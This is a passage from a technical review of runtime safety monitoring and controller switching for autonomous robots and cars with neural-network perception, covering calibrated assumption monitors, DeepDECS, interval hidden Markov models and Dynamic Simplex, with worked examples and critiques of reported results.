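The error bound for safety has two more terms, because a machine may stay safe in a way that the engineers' model does not describe, or even though an assumption has failed. Let the probabilities of safety in these two situations be at most a and b. If the combined confidence has an average error of at most c as an estimate of whether the assumptions hold, its average error as an estimate of safety is at most a + b + c.

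The bound on overconfidence is simpler. The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the confidence overstates the probability of safety by no more than it overstates the probability that the assumptions hold. If the machine stays safe after an assumption fails, the estimate is too cautious, which is less dangerous than overconfidence.

The power product comes from another of the paper's results, which guarantees only a 25% probability that both assumptions hold when perfectly calibrated monitors give a product of 0.5. Under the stated conditions, the true probability is actually at least 0.5, because for any fixed product, one monitor's output must be high where the other's is low. Overconfidence in the product must therefore come from a miscalibrated monitor or a failure of the independence conditions.

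### The underwater vehicle and the mountain car

The simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and inspects it with sonar. It counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The safety proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the region the proof covers, and that the vehicle moves as the model predicts. A program tests the second assumption against the last four observations. The vehicle starts 12 to 22 metres from the pipe and must turn sharply, and in a third of the runs a fin may stick and limit the turn.

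Ruchkin and colleagues collected 3,880 readings from 194 runs. They calibrated on half the data and tested on the other half, over 20 random splits. In the table, the worst overconfidence is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeded the observed frequency of safety in any of ten confidence ranges. A negative value means the estimate was cautious in every range.

| Estimator of safety | Average calibration error | Worst overconfidence | AUROC |
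|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Power product | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The product ranks situations only slightly better than the position monitor alone, and its average calibration error is practically the same, but it is less overconfident. The power product has the same AUROC and gives conservative estimates, but its average error is larger. Sequential Bayes ranks situations best by a wide margin.

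The second test was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must first roll back to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The car had to reach the top within 110 steps. One assumption concerned its starting position and sensor errors, and the other required the gentler of two possible slopes. The monitor for the first assumption had an AUROC of 0.987 for predicting whether that assumption held, but only 0.70 for predicting whether the car would succeed. The product raised the AUROC for success to 0.78 and had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.24 for the better calibrated monitor alone. Sequential Bayes had a calibration error of 0.33, worse than either monitor.

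The theoretical bound gives little information about the underwater vehicle. The monitors' largest calibration errors were about 0.41 and 0.32, which make the bound at least 0.86, while the measured error with respect to the assumptions was 0.11. Average calibration can therefore be acceptable even when the worst-case guarantee is very weak.

Engineers can also penalise overconfidence more heavily when they calibrate the monitors. For the underwater vehicle, this changed the product's worst overconfidence from 0.18 to −0.08 but raised its average error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the mountain car it hardly helped, because one monitor became more overconfident in its highest range, above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

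### Check results as a guide to a network's errors

DeepDECS does not need a proof about the neural network. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, measure the network's errors and design a controller that allows for them. They use two checks on each classification:

- The confidence check passes if the network's calibrated confidence in its answer is at least 0.8.
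- The robustness check passes if no change to the input smaller than a set distance could change the answer.

Two checks can pass or fail in four combinations. For each combination, the engineers compile a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gave each answer for each true class. At runtime, the checks' results determine which matrix describes the network's current reliability.

In an invented example, the delivery robot stops at kerbs and a network classifies the road as "clear" or "vehicle coming". The robot always waits after "vehicle coming". A collision costs 200 times as much as a wait, so it should proceed after "clear" only if the chance of a vehicle is below 0.5%. In 10,000 test cases with the answer "clear", the results are:

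| Confidence check | Robustness check | "Clear" answers | Vehicles actually coming | Chance of a vehicle | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | Proceed |
| Passed | Failed | 500 | 5 | 1% | Wait |
| Failed | Passed | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | Proceed |
| Failed | Failed | 500 | 40 | 8% | Wait |

Without the checks, the overall chance of a vehicle would be 0.57%, and the robot would have to wait even when the network found the road clear. With the checks, it proceeds in 9,000 cases and meets 12 vehicles, a rate of 0.13%. A rule that only counted failed checks would treat the two middle rows alike. But the difference between those rows depends on only nine vehicles, so the engineers would need more data before relying on it.

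Calinescu and colleagues prove that an additional check can never make the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, because the matrices show that a failed result is a good sign. The controller can ignore a check that gives random results. The proof assumes that the error probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimated from test data, which each extra check divides into smaller groups.

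### From confusion matrices to a controller

The table treats each kerb separately, but a robot that waits will have to look again. DeepDECS represents this repetition with a Markov model. The engineers first write a model of the robot with perfect perception, and a program then replaces the true situation, wherever the controller would use it, with the network's answer and the check pattern. For true class k, answer j and check pattern v, the probability is

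p(j, v given k) = (test cases of class k with answer j and pattern v) / (all test cases of class k)

The controller's settings are the probabilities of waiting for each answer and pattern. The model tracks the true situation to calculate collisions, but the controller's decisions cannot depend on it.

In the experiment, a simulated robot moves between waypoints and may meet another moving object. A small network predicts whether they are on a collision course from the object's relative position, speed and direction. The published counts for the confidence check are:

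| True situation | Check | Answer: "collision course" | Answer: "no collision course" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| No collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When there was no collision course, the network was right 95% of the time if the check passed and 50% if it failed. When there was one, the difference was smaller, at 93% and 89%.

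The model's constants make it possible to calculate what a controller would achieve. Another object is nearby with probability 0.8, and is then on a collision course with probability 0.25. Let w₁ be the probability that the robot waits when there is a collision course and w₂ the probability that it waits when there is none. At each look, it waits with probability r and sets off towards a collision with probability c:

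r = 0.8 × (0.25w₁ + 0.75w₂)

c = 0.8 × 0.25 × (1 − w₁)

The robot looks again after every wait, so the total probability of a collision is c/(1 − r). The journey between waypoints takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 seconds and a collision adds 2.57. A calculation from these constants and the published counts, which is not in the paper, gives:

| Rule | Probability of no collision | Average time |
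|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 80.0% | 10.5 s |
| Wait after every "collision course" answer | 97.2% | 12.3 s |
| Also wait after "no collision course" if the check fails | 98.8% | 14.0 s |
| Ignore the check and also wait after 83% of "no collision course" answers, chosen at random | 98.8% | 22.6 s |

The last two rules are equally safe, but the one that uses the check saves more than eight seconds, because it makes the robot wait mainly when the network is less reliable.

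### Searching for good controllers

Calinescu and colleagues varied each waiting probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers for a single check. They evaluated each one with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a Markov model. They discarded controllers with less than a 90% chance of avoiding a collision and kept the Pareto-optimal ones, for which any safer controller takes longer and any quicker one is less safe.

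Using either check brought the results closer to those possible with perfect perception, and using both brought them slightly closer still. When the search assumed the network was always right, the predicted results differed from the actual ones, and only two of the controllers it selected were predicted to meet the 90% requirement. The search took under an hour on a laptop.

The paper describes the 90% requirement as applying to a whole journey, but the model covers only the stretch from one waypoint to the next. If a controller barely met the requirement on each stretch, its chance of completing ten stretches without a collision would be 35%.

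*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also tests the controllers in the simulator, with 100 journeys at each of three lengths (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The predicted and observed averages got closer as the journeys got longer. This supports the model's arithmetic, but the data for the confusion matrices came from the same simulator, so the test could not show how the controllers would perform in a different environment.

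The second application is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate and other data. The controller responds with any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration. It has to limit the accumulated risk and the nuisance of the alerts over a 45-minute trip.

With three classes, eight alert combinations and four check patterns, there are 8¹² possible controllers, or about 69 billion. The search for approximate solutions therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, and ran for five hours. In the preprint, the average distance between the results and those for perfect perception was 300 without checks, 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. Either check alone provided most of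 the reduction.

The network's data came from people in a driving simulator, but Calinescu and colleagues evaluated the alert controllers only in the Markov model. Running both checks took 110 milliseconds per classification, far less than the 30 seconds that the relevant United Nations regulation allows for establishing that a driver is unavailable.

A weakness of both applications is that the model treats classifications as independent of one another given the true situation. If a network misses an inattentive driver one time in three, the probability of five independent misses in a row is 0.4%. But if the driver's sunglasses cause the error, the network may miss the inattention for the entire trip. Likewise, waiting and looking again helps the robot only if the next classification is not wrong for the same reason.

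### Tracking what the monitors cannot observe

A hidden Markov model can represent a lasting cause such as sunglasses or a stuck fin. It contains states that the monitor cannot observe, the probabilities of moving between them and the probability of each observation in each state. After every observation, the monitor updates the probability of each hidden state. Its risk estimate is the average

risk = sum over states s of P(s given the observations so far) × risk(s)

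where risk(s) is the probability of breaking a safety requirement within a set number of steps from state s.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an underwater vehicle's working fin has a 1% chance of sticking at each step and then stays stuck. The vehicle turns slowly in 70% of steps with a stuck fin and in 10% with a working one. Its risk of coming too close to the pipe is 60% with a stuck fin and 2% with a working one. If the fin works at the start, successive slow turns have this effect:

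| Slow turns in a row | Chance that the fin is stuck | Average risk | Risk in the more likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 36% | 23% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 49% | 60% |

After two slow turns, a monitor that considered only the more likely state would still report 2%. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier method because it selects a single state in this way.

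Their own work, from February 2026, addresses uncertainty about the model's probabilities by replacing each transition probability with an interval and reporting the highest risk possible within those intervals. For example, if the fin's chance of sticking is between 0.5% and 3% per step, the risk after two slow turns is between 15% and 39%, and the monitor reports 39%.

The intervals start almost as wide as possible and change as simulated runs arrive. If the system has visited a state N times in the new data and made a particular transition k times, each end of the interval becomes

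new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

where n is the weight given to earlier data. For example, 20 transitions in 100 visits turn an interval from 0.10 to 0.40 into one from 0.15 to 0.30 if n is 100. If the new data conflict with the interval, the method uses a smaller n so that the old estimate counts for less. It then looks for sequences of observations where the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart, and runs more simulations from the corresponding states.

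If the engineers have chosen the right states, the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit. As long as the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the monitor never understates the risk compared with the best estimate possible from the same observations. With a finite amount of data, the true probabilities may lie outside the intervals, and the monitor could then understate the risk.

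Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems that included an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic and one robot observing another. In one of the robot problems, a model that used a single estimate for each probability understated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval model overstated it almost every time. The interval model also did better than two methods that learned risks directly from observations.

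The setup of that comparison favoured the interval model. The test problems were Markov models, the learner received the correct states in the main tests, and one competitor had been designed for systems without random behaviour. When the learner lacked some state variables in a snakes-and-ladders problem, the interval model too sometimes understated the risk. On the largest problems, every method's estimates were far from the best possible, and one problem exceeded the 12-hour limit. In a medium-sized problem, each interval estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the model with single probabilities.

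### Monitors that depend on one another

The effect of dependence depends on how the machine combines its safeguards. Suppose that two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9:

| Requirement | Independent assumptions | Assumptions that always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Both must hold | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| At least one must hold | 0.99 | 0.90 |

When failures share a cause, the product is too cautious if both assumptions must hold, but it makes redundant sensors look much safer than they are, because the chance of losing both rises from 1% to 10%. Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. This is true of redundant safeguards, but when all the assumptions must hold, a shared cause is what makes independence conservative.

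Even if engineers know nothing about the dependence between the two assumptions, they can bound the probability that both hold. It is at least M₁ + M₂ − 1 and at most the smaller of M₁ and M₂. For two confidences of 0.9, the probability lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so the independence assumption matters little. For two confidences of 0.5, it lies anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so engineers need to know the dependence.

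Data on how the monitors behave together can replace the assumption that they are independent. DeepDECS counts whole patterns of check results, so it correctly handles checks that duplicate each other. This mattered in both of its experiments, where only three of the four patterns occurred because every input that passed one check also passed the other. But the number of patterns doubles with each added check. Logistic regression needs less data because it fits one weight per monitor, but it can miss more complicated relationships. Ruchkin and colleagues also suggest copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into a joint one with a chosen dependence, but leave them to future work.

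Another solution is to include the shared cause in the model's state, as ReSonAte does with rain. A hidden Markov model can do this even for a cause that no detector measures directly.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled data | System model | What must remain stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of confidences | Separate recordings for each monitor, showing when its assumption held | A model precise enough for a safety proof | Each monitor's calibration |
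| Logistic regression or sequential Bayes | Recordings of all monitors together | The same | The monitors' calibration and their dependence |
| DeepDECS | A representative test set with true classes | A Markov model of the system with perfect perception | The network's error rates and the model's other probabilities |
| Interval hidden Markov model | Simulated runs that record the true states | The states and possible transitions | The transition and observation probabilities |

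The product is most convenient when separate teams develop the monitors, since nobody has to record them together. DeepDECS is the only one of these methods that outputs a choice of action. The others produce an estimate that a decision manager would still have to compare with the risk under the safe controller.

All of them depend on stable error rates. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that later operates in snow. The summer confusion matrices would no longer match the conditions, and the controller might violate its requirements even if every calculation was correct. Separate matrices for summer and winter would help if the robot could determine which applied. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate model of perception errors for each environmental condition.

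Another option is to redesign the controller during operation. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that a robot monitors its input data for changes, updates its network and computes a new controller from the new error rates. Estimating those rates still requires labelled examples, which are scarce just after conditions change. Until the robot has enough, it needs a cautious controller that does not depend on the old rates.

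## Dynamic Simplex: switching controllers in both directions

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) chooses between two controllers while a simulated car is driving, whereas DeepDECS sets its waiting rules before the robot starts moving. Dynamic Simplex uses the estimated likelihood of a collision directly in this choice, a step Hartsell and colleagues had left to future work. It can also switch back from the safe controller. Many older Simplex designs leave the safe controller in charge once it has taken over, so one heavy shower can slow a car for the rest of its journey.

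### The state and the reward

The car drives in CARLA, the simulator that ReSonAte used. The car's performance controller is a neural network called Learning by Cheating, which steers using three forward cameras. The safe controller is a slower autopilot that follows waypoints from the simulator's map and uses a camera that labels every pixel by object type.

Luo and colleagues treat switching as a semi-Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a Markov model with a choice of actions in each state and a reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the ordinary version all steps are equally long. In a semi-Markov process their length varies, which suits a car because rain, alarms and junctions do not arrive on a fixed schedule. The state consists of:

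- the car's speed and the controller in charge
- the road type, its curvature, its traffic signs and the density of traffic
- cloud, rain and standing water
- sensor failures and detector alarms, including those of the autoencoder detector that Cai and Koutsoukos developed
- the number of switches so far

The decision manager has two actions, to keep the present controller or to switch. The reward for each step is

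R = α₁ × speed − α₂ × likelihood of collision − α₃ × cost of switching

with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5.

The first two terms come from a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator trained on its results. Luo and colleagues ran 111,800 simulations with each controller on 50 road segments, varying the weather, the traffic and the faults in the cameras. The surrogate learns the joint effect of these conditions, so it does not need ReSonAte's assumption that alarms are independent. It also gives a separate prediction for each controller. However, the simulations covered 164 hours of driving, or at most about five seconds each on average, so they can hardly show dangers that build up over several minutes.

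### The forward switch

While the performance controller drives, the decision manager compares the two controllers' single-step rewards. In the following invented example, speed is a fraction of the car's maximum, and switching controllers reduces the reward by 0.05.

| Conditions | Controller | Speed | Likelihood of collision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | Performance | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
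| Dry road | Safe | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Heavy rain, blocked camera | Performance | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Heavy rain, blocked camera | Safe | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The car keeps the performance controller on the dry road and makes a forward switch in the rain. The comparison takes very little time because it uses only the surrogate's predictions for the current state. During a slow calculation, the car would remain under the more dangerous controller.

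The weights determine how much extra collision risk the system accepts in exchange for speed. In the example, the car would keep the performance controller until that controller's likelihood of collision exceeded the safe controller's by 45 percentage points. The delivery robot, for which a collision was 1,000 times as bad as an interval's delay, would switch at a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The actual trade-off in the experiment depends on how the software scales speed. The reward also doesn't measure severity, so scraping a wall counts as much as hitting a pedestrian.

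### The reverse switch

When the safe controller is driving, switching back a second or so late normally only wastes time. It is harder to avoid handing control back just before the danger returns. SOTER, an earlier framework, makes the reverse switch only if every state that either controller could soon reach is safe. Luo and colleagues consider this too conservative and compare likely futures instead.

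Suppose the rain stops for one road segment and then resumes. On the dry segment, the reward is 0.48 with the performance controller and 0.40 with the safe one. On the rainy segment that follows, the reward is 0.35 with the safe controller and much lower with the performance controller. Each switch subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and the second segment's value is multiplied by 0.9.

| Plan | Dry segment | Rainy segment | Total |
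|---|---|---|---|
| Switch back, then forward again | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Keep the safe controller | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.715 |

A one-step comparison would hand control back, because 0.43 is more than 0.40. Looking one segment further shows that the car should wait.

With more segments, uncertain weather and possible faults, there are too many futures to list. Luo and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At each state in the tree, it selects the action with the highest value of

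average result so far + √2 × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

In this example of one simulation, again with invented numbers, the safe controller is driving on a main road and the search has already run 20 simulations.

1. The search has tried staying with the safe controller 14 times, with an average result of 1.1, and switching 6 times, with an average of 0.9. The formula gives 1.75 for staying and 1.90 for switching, so this simulation begins with a switch.
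2. The surrogate predicts a speed of 12 m/s under the performance controller. The car would reach the next segment, an intersection 120 metres ahead, in 10 seconds.
3. Other models draw random future events. They put the next alarm 15 seconds away and produce no sensor failure before then. The next weather reading is due in 12 seconds. The intersection comes first, so it ends the step.
4. The step earns 0.8 for speed, less 0.05 for the likelihood of collision and 0.05 for the switch, which makes 0.70.
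5. The search has not visited the resulting state before, so it estimates its value by choosing at random between staying and switching until the end of the planning period. Heavy rain arrives in this particular future, and the estimate is only 0.20.
6. The result is 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.88. The average for switching falls slightly, from 0.900 to 0.897.

After 500 such simulations, the search returns how often it chose each action at the start. If 400 began by staying, that is a strong recommendation to stay. The planning period lasts until the car would have finished the next three road segments.

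The printed algorithm applies the factor of 0.9 once per event, however long the event lasts. A danger 30 seconds away therefore counts for less if several alarms and weather readings come before it than if none do. Discounting by elapsed time would avoid this.

### Rules for the handover

The system uses a search to decide whether a reverse switch is worthwhile and fixed rules to determine where it is allowed. The car can switch back on main roads, overpasses and freeways, but not at intersections, on roundabouts or during lane changes. Forward switches have no such restriction, but the car first slows to a speed the autopilot can handle.

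The incoming controller also needs a warm-up. Only one controller normally runs, to save computation, so the idle one has no information about the car's current situation. The software first runs the idle controller without letting it steer, then gives it control. Even if the decision to make a forward switch is quick, the outgoing controller keeps driving during the warm-up.

In an ablation study, removing the location rules made little difference on three of four test tracks. On the freeway, the car finished all 30 runs with the rules and 26 of 30 without them. Luo and colleagues suggest that switching at freeway speeds can make the car unstable. The evidence that the rules help is only suggestive, since all four failures would fall in the same group by chance 12.5% of the time.

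### Results on four tracks

Luo and colleagues built ten tracks and report results for four: a busy downtown, a suburb with an overpass, a long freeway, and a tunnel that leads into a city. They ran each of five configurations 30 times on every track, starting in random weather:

- the performance controller alone
- the autopilot alone
- one-way Simplex, which can only make the forward switch
- two-way Simplex, which uses the one-step comparison in both directions
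- Dynamic Simplex, which uses the one-step comparison for the forward switch and tree search for the reverse switch

They repeated the tests with a permanent fault, in which the centre camera became blocked at a random moment and stayed blocked, and with intermittent blockages that strong sunlight or heavy rain made more likely. The table shows how many of its 120 runs each configuration failed to complete. The numbers in brackets are for the downtown, suburb, freeway and tunnel tracks, in that order.

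| Configuration | No fault | Permanent fault | Intermittent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance controller | 32 (30, 1, 1, 0) | 72 (30, 5, 28, 9) | 34 (30, 0, 3, 1) |
| Autopilot | 30 (0, 30, 0, 0) | 30 (0, 30, 0, 0) | 30 (0, 30, 0, 0) |
| One-way Simplex | 31 (0, 30, 1, 0) | 31 (0, 30, 0, 1) | 30 (0, 30, 0, 0) |
| Two-way Simplex | 3 (2, 0, 1, 0) | 33 (10, 15, 8, 0) | 21 (2, 11, 8, 0) |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 (0, 6, 0, 0) | 3 (0, 3, 0, 0) |

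The performance controller never finished the downtown track, and the supposedly safe autopilot never finished the suburban one. One-way Simplex also failed every suburban run, presumably because it handed control to the autopilot and could not switch back. Luo and colleagues present reverse switching mainly as a way to recover performance, but Dynamic Simplex needed it to finish the suburban track at all. A decision manager that estimated risk only for the performance controller would have treated the autopilot as safe by definition and missed the autopilot's risk in the suburb.

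Two-way Simplex and Dynamic Simplex differ only in how they decide on the reverse switch, so comparing them shows the effect of looking ahead. Without faults, the difference of three failures to one means little. With faults, the differences of 33 to 6 and 21 to 3 are very unlikely to be due to chance. Two-way Simplex's one-step comparison can hand control back during a brief improvement, while Dynamic Simplex's search also accounts for the blocked camera's effect on later segments.

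The median travel times without faults, in seconds, were:

| Configuration | Downtown | Suburb | Freeway | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance controller | None finished | 92 | 291 | 85 |
| Autopilot | 253 | None finished | 607 | 186 |
| One-way Simplex | 251 | None finished | 565 | 146 |
| Two-way Simplex | 129 | 108 | 427 | 117 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 152 | 111 | 362 | 106 |

On the three tracks the performance controller could finish, Dynamic Simplex took 20% to 25% longer. It was 36% to 39% quicker than one-way Simplex downtown and on the freeway. With faults, this advantage shrank to between 3% and 8% because the car spent more time under the autopilot. For example, with a permanent fault, the median freeway time was 492 seconds for Dynamic Simplex and 514 for one-way Simplex.

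Some of the printed times may be misleading. On the tunnel track, each of the five configurations has the same median time in all three conditions, to the hundredth of a second, even though the numbers of failures differ, so the values for the two fault conditions may have been copied from the first condition. Medians also look better when the slow or dangerous runs do not finish. The performance controller's median freeway time fell from 291 to 243 seconds when its camera was blocked, but only 2 of its 30 runs reached the end.

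### What the infraction score hides

Luo and colleagues measure safety with an infraction score, on which 1 is best:

score = 0.5 × share of the route completed + 0.25 if no vehicle was hit + 0.25 if nothing else was hit

Dynamic Simplex had a median score of 1 on every track in every condition. With a permanent fault, two-way Simplex fell to 0.70 downtown, 0.86 in the suburb and 0.75 on the freeway.

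The formula penalises collisions lightly. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle scores 0.75, while one that stops harmlessly after a third of the route scores 0.67 and one that never leaves the start scores 0.5. The median is also insensitive to rare accidents. In the suburb, Dynamic Simplex failed to finish 6 of 30 runs with a permanent fault and still had a median of 1. Collisions per kilometre, with their impact speeds, would have measured risk better.

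The scores also contradict the paper's statement that the permanent fault made the performance controller collide in all cases. With that fault, the controller's median score was 1 in the suburb and on the tunnel track, which is possible only if at least about half of those runs had no collisions.

### Search time and the cost of switching

Luo and colleagues tested four lengths of search:

| Simulations per decision | Average decision time | Average travel time | Average infraction score | Average number of switches |
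|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 s | 235 s | 0.95 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 0.94 s | 197 s | 1 | 5.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.64 s | 232 s | 1 | 5.00 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 231 s | 1 | 3.33 |

Longer searches led to fewer switches, as expected if short ones sometimes led the system to treat a passing improvement as a lasting one. The travel times follow no clear pattern. Even if 500 simulations were the best choice, doubling them should not have added 35 seconds to the trip, since the longer calculation adds less than a second per decision. The average numbers of switches are all consistent with as few as 12 runs, so the difference in travel time may be noise.

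Switching controllers has drawbacks that the speed term alone does not capture, such as slowing down, warming up the other controller and risking instability. Without faults, Dynamic Simplex made between 0.7 and 3.0 reverse switches per run, depending on the track, and two-way Simplex made between 1.5 and 4.7. With a permanent fault, Dynamic Simplex switched back more often than two-way Simplex in the suburb and on the tunnel track, so fewer switches cannot fully explain its better record.

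In the sensitivity analysis, Luo and colleagues kept the safety weight α₂ at 1 and tried 25 combinations of the other two weights. Raising α₃ reduced the number of switches. The car drove fastest with α₁ at 1 and α₃ at 0, but it had more failures or collisions. It was much slower with α₁ at 0 and α₃ at 1. They chose the weights of 1 and 0.5 by manual tuning, using travel times and safety scores.

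They generally avoided tuning α₂ because it could harm safety. Yet only the ratios between the weights affect which plan has the highest reward. Dividing α₁ and α₃ by four ranks the plans the same way as multiplying α₂ by four, so they did vary the relative penalty for a collision. They did not try penalties in the hundreds or thousands, which many people would consider more appropriate for a car on a public road.

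### How high a price guarantees safety

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how large the penalty for an unsafe state must be if the best switching policy is never to enter one. Their software also learns to switch in both directions. Let r be the largest reward for one step, γ the discount factor and n the number of possible states. The penalty is

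r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

The rewards the machine can collect add up to at most r/(1 − γ). If a fixed policy ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so within n steps, so the discounted penalty is still more than γⁿ times its original size. This outweighs all the possible rewards combined, so any unsafe policy has a negative total. A safe policy has a total of zero or more, so it always scores higher.

In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of a training run, 150 or 400 steps, and used a discount factor of 0.995. The formula then gives penalties of about 420 and 1,490 times the reward for one step. Dynamic Simplex weights speed and the likelihood of collision equally, so it has no comparable guarantee.

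The calculation assumes that each action has only one possible result. If results are random, the formula also divides by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. With 150 steps, each with two equally likely results, this raises the penalty by a factor of about 10⁴⁵. In traffic, where every controller has some chance of a collision, there may be no perfectly safe policy, and engineers have to choose how large to make the penalty. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which training may fail to reach.

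Miller and colleagues compared their method with look-ahead rules in simulated scenarios where vehicles or aircraft follow a leader. Most of these rules let the untrusted controller continue until a forecast showed it entering an unsafe state. They sometimes switched too late, as the delivery robot would if it checked only for a collision in the next cycle, and a longer forecast does not generally fix this. The learned policy stayed safe in all the reported scenarios, including from starting conditions absent from its training. It also usually used the untrusted controller more than the look-ahead rules did, although a reachability-based rule used it more in two scenarios, one with an obstacle and one with four followers.

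This problem affects the tree search in Dynamic Simplex less, because the search simulates later switches to the safe controller as well as continued use of the performance controller. It still depends on how well the surrogate identifies states from which the autopilot cannot recover.

### When the forecasts are wrong

The surrogate is itself a learned component, and it can encounter conditions unlike its training data. Luo and colleagues trained it on the 50 road segments that make up their tracks, with camera faults of the same general kind as those in the tests. Snow or an unmapped roadworks site might produce a confident but wrong prediction. The autoencoder detector would not necessarily reveal this, because it checks only whether the camera images are unfamiliar, and not whether the surrogate was trained on a similar combination of road, weather and alarms. If the surrogate underestimated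 the autopilot's likelihood of collision in a new place, a forward switch would make a collision more likely.

The planner also had unusually good forecasts. Luo and colleagues generated the intermittent blockages with an exponential function of weather and location, and used the same kind of function in the search to predict them. They modelled future weather and traffic as random because they had generated them randomly. Given enough time, the search converges on the best action according to its model, so the experiment shows the benefit of looking ahead when that model is approximately right. A car on a real road would have to learn how often its lenses get dirty.

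The autopilot also had an advantage because it received the positions of traffic signs from the simulator and did not use the camera that the tests blocked. A real fallback controller would have been less dependable if its camera were behind the same dirty windscreen as the performance controller's.

*Adaptive Decision-Making in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Luo, 2024) suggests that engineers could update the model on site or remotely while the safe controller drives. This would help after conditions change, provided the safe controller still works in the new ones.

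### Planning without a ready-made safe controller

*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement. Its method, ADA-MCTS, plans cautiously at first after the environment changes, then less cautiously where it has learned how the new environment behaves. It assumes that something else, such as an anomaly detector, has reported the change.

A Bayesian neural network predicts the result of each action. Its weights have a range of plausible values, so the software can draw several versions of the network and compare their predictions. Disagreement between the versions indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that each version predicts in the environment. If neither has risen by more than a set threshold compared with the old model, the tree search draws future states from the new model. Otherwise it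 assumes the worst next state that the old model allows.

The tests used small grid worlds in which a character tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole or off a cliff. The character originally moved in the intended direction with probability 0.7, and the experimenters then changed this probability without revealing the new value. The table compares the average reward of an ordinary tree search that kept the old model with that of ADA-MCTS. Higher is better.

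| World | New probability of moving as intended | Ordinary search, old model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.4 | −0.52 | 0.78 |
| Cliff | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Frozen lake | 0.4 | −0.89 | 0.43 |
| Frozen lake | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Bridge | 0.4 | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| Bridge | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Caution helped a lot on the cliff and the lake when the ground became more slippery, but it reduced the reward when movement became perfectly reliable. It helped little on the slippery bridge, because every route there risks a fall. A decision manager has the same problem if both of its controllers are likely to cause a collision.

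Each decision took between 3.7 and 6.7 seconds on average, about a quarter of the time an older cautious search needed. At 50 km/h, a car travels 50 to 90 metres in that time. *Act as You Learn* extends the idea behind Dynamic Simplex but includes no driving test, so it does not retest the car's results.

### A faster test for switching back

Jäger and colleagues, whose wheeled robot follows a planned path, use a much simpler rule for the reverse switch, of the same kind as the one that Nesti and colleagues used for their pole. The safe controller hands control back when

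xᵀPx ≤ αc

where x contains the robot's distance from the path and its error in heading, and P and c define the ellipsoid. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the weights in Dynamic Simplex. Making it smaller requires the robot to recover further before the switch, so the rule needs no fixed waiting time.

Their whole decision procedure usually takes a small fraction of a millisecond, compared with 0.94 seconds for the tree search. But the procedure tests only whether the robot is back near its path. If a dirty camera had made the neural network steer badly, the robot could return to the path, hand control back to the network and stray again. The tree search can account for the dirty camera, but it cannot prove that the autopilot could recover after the switch. A decision manager could require both tests, running the search only when the robot is already inside the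 smaller ellipsoid.

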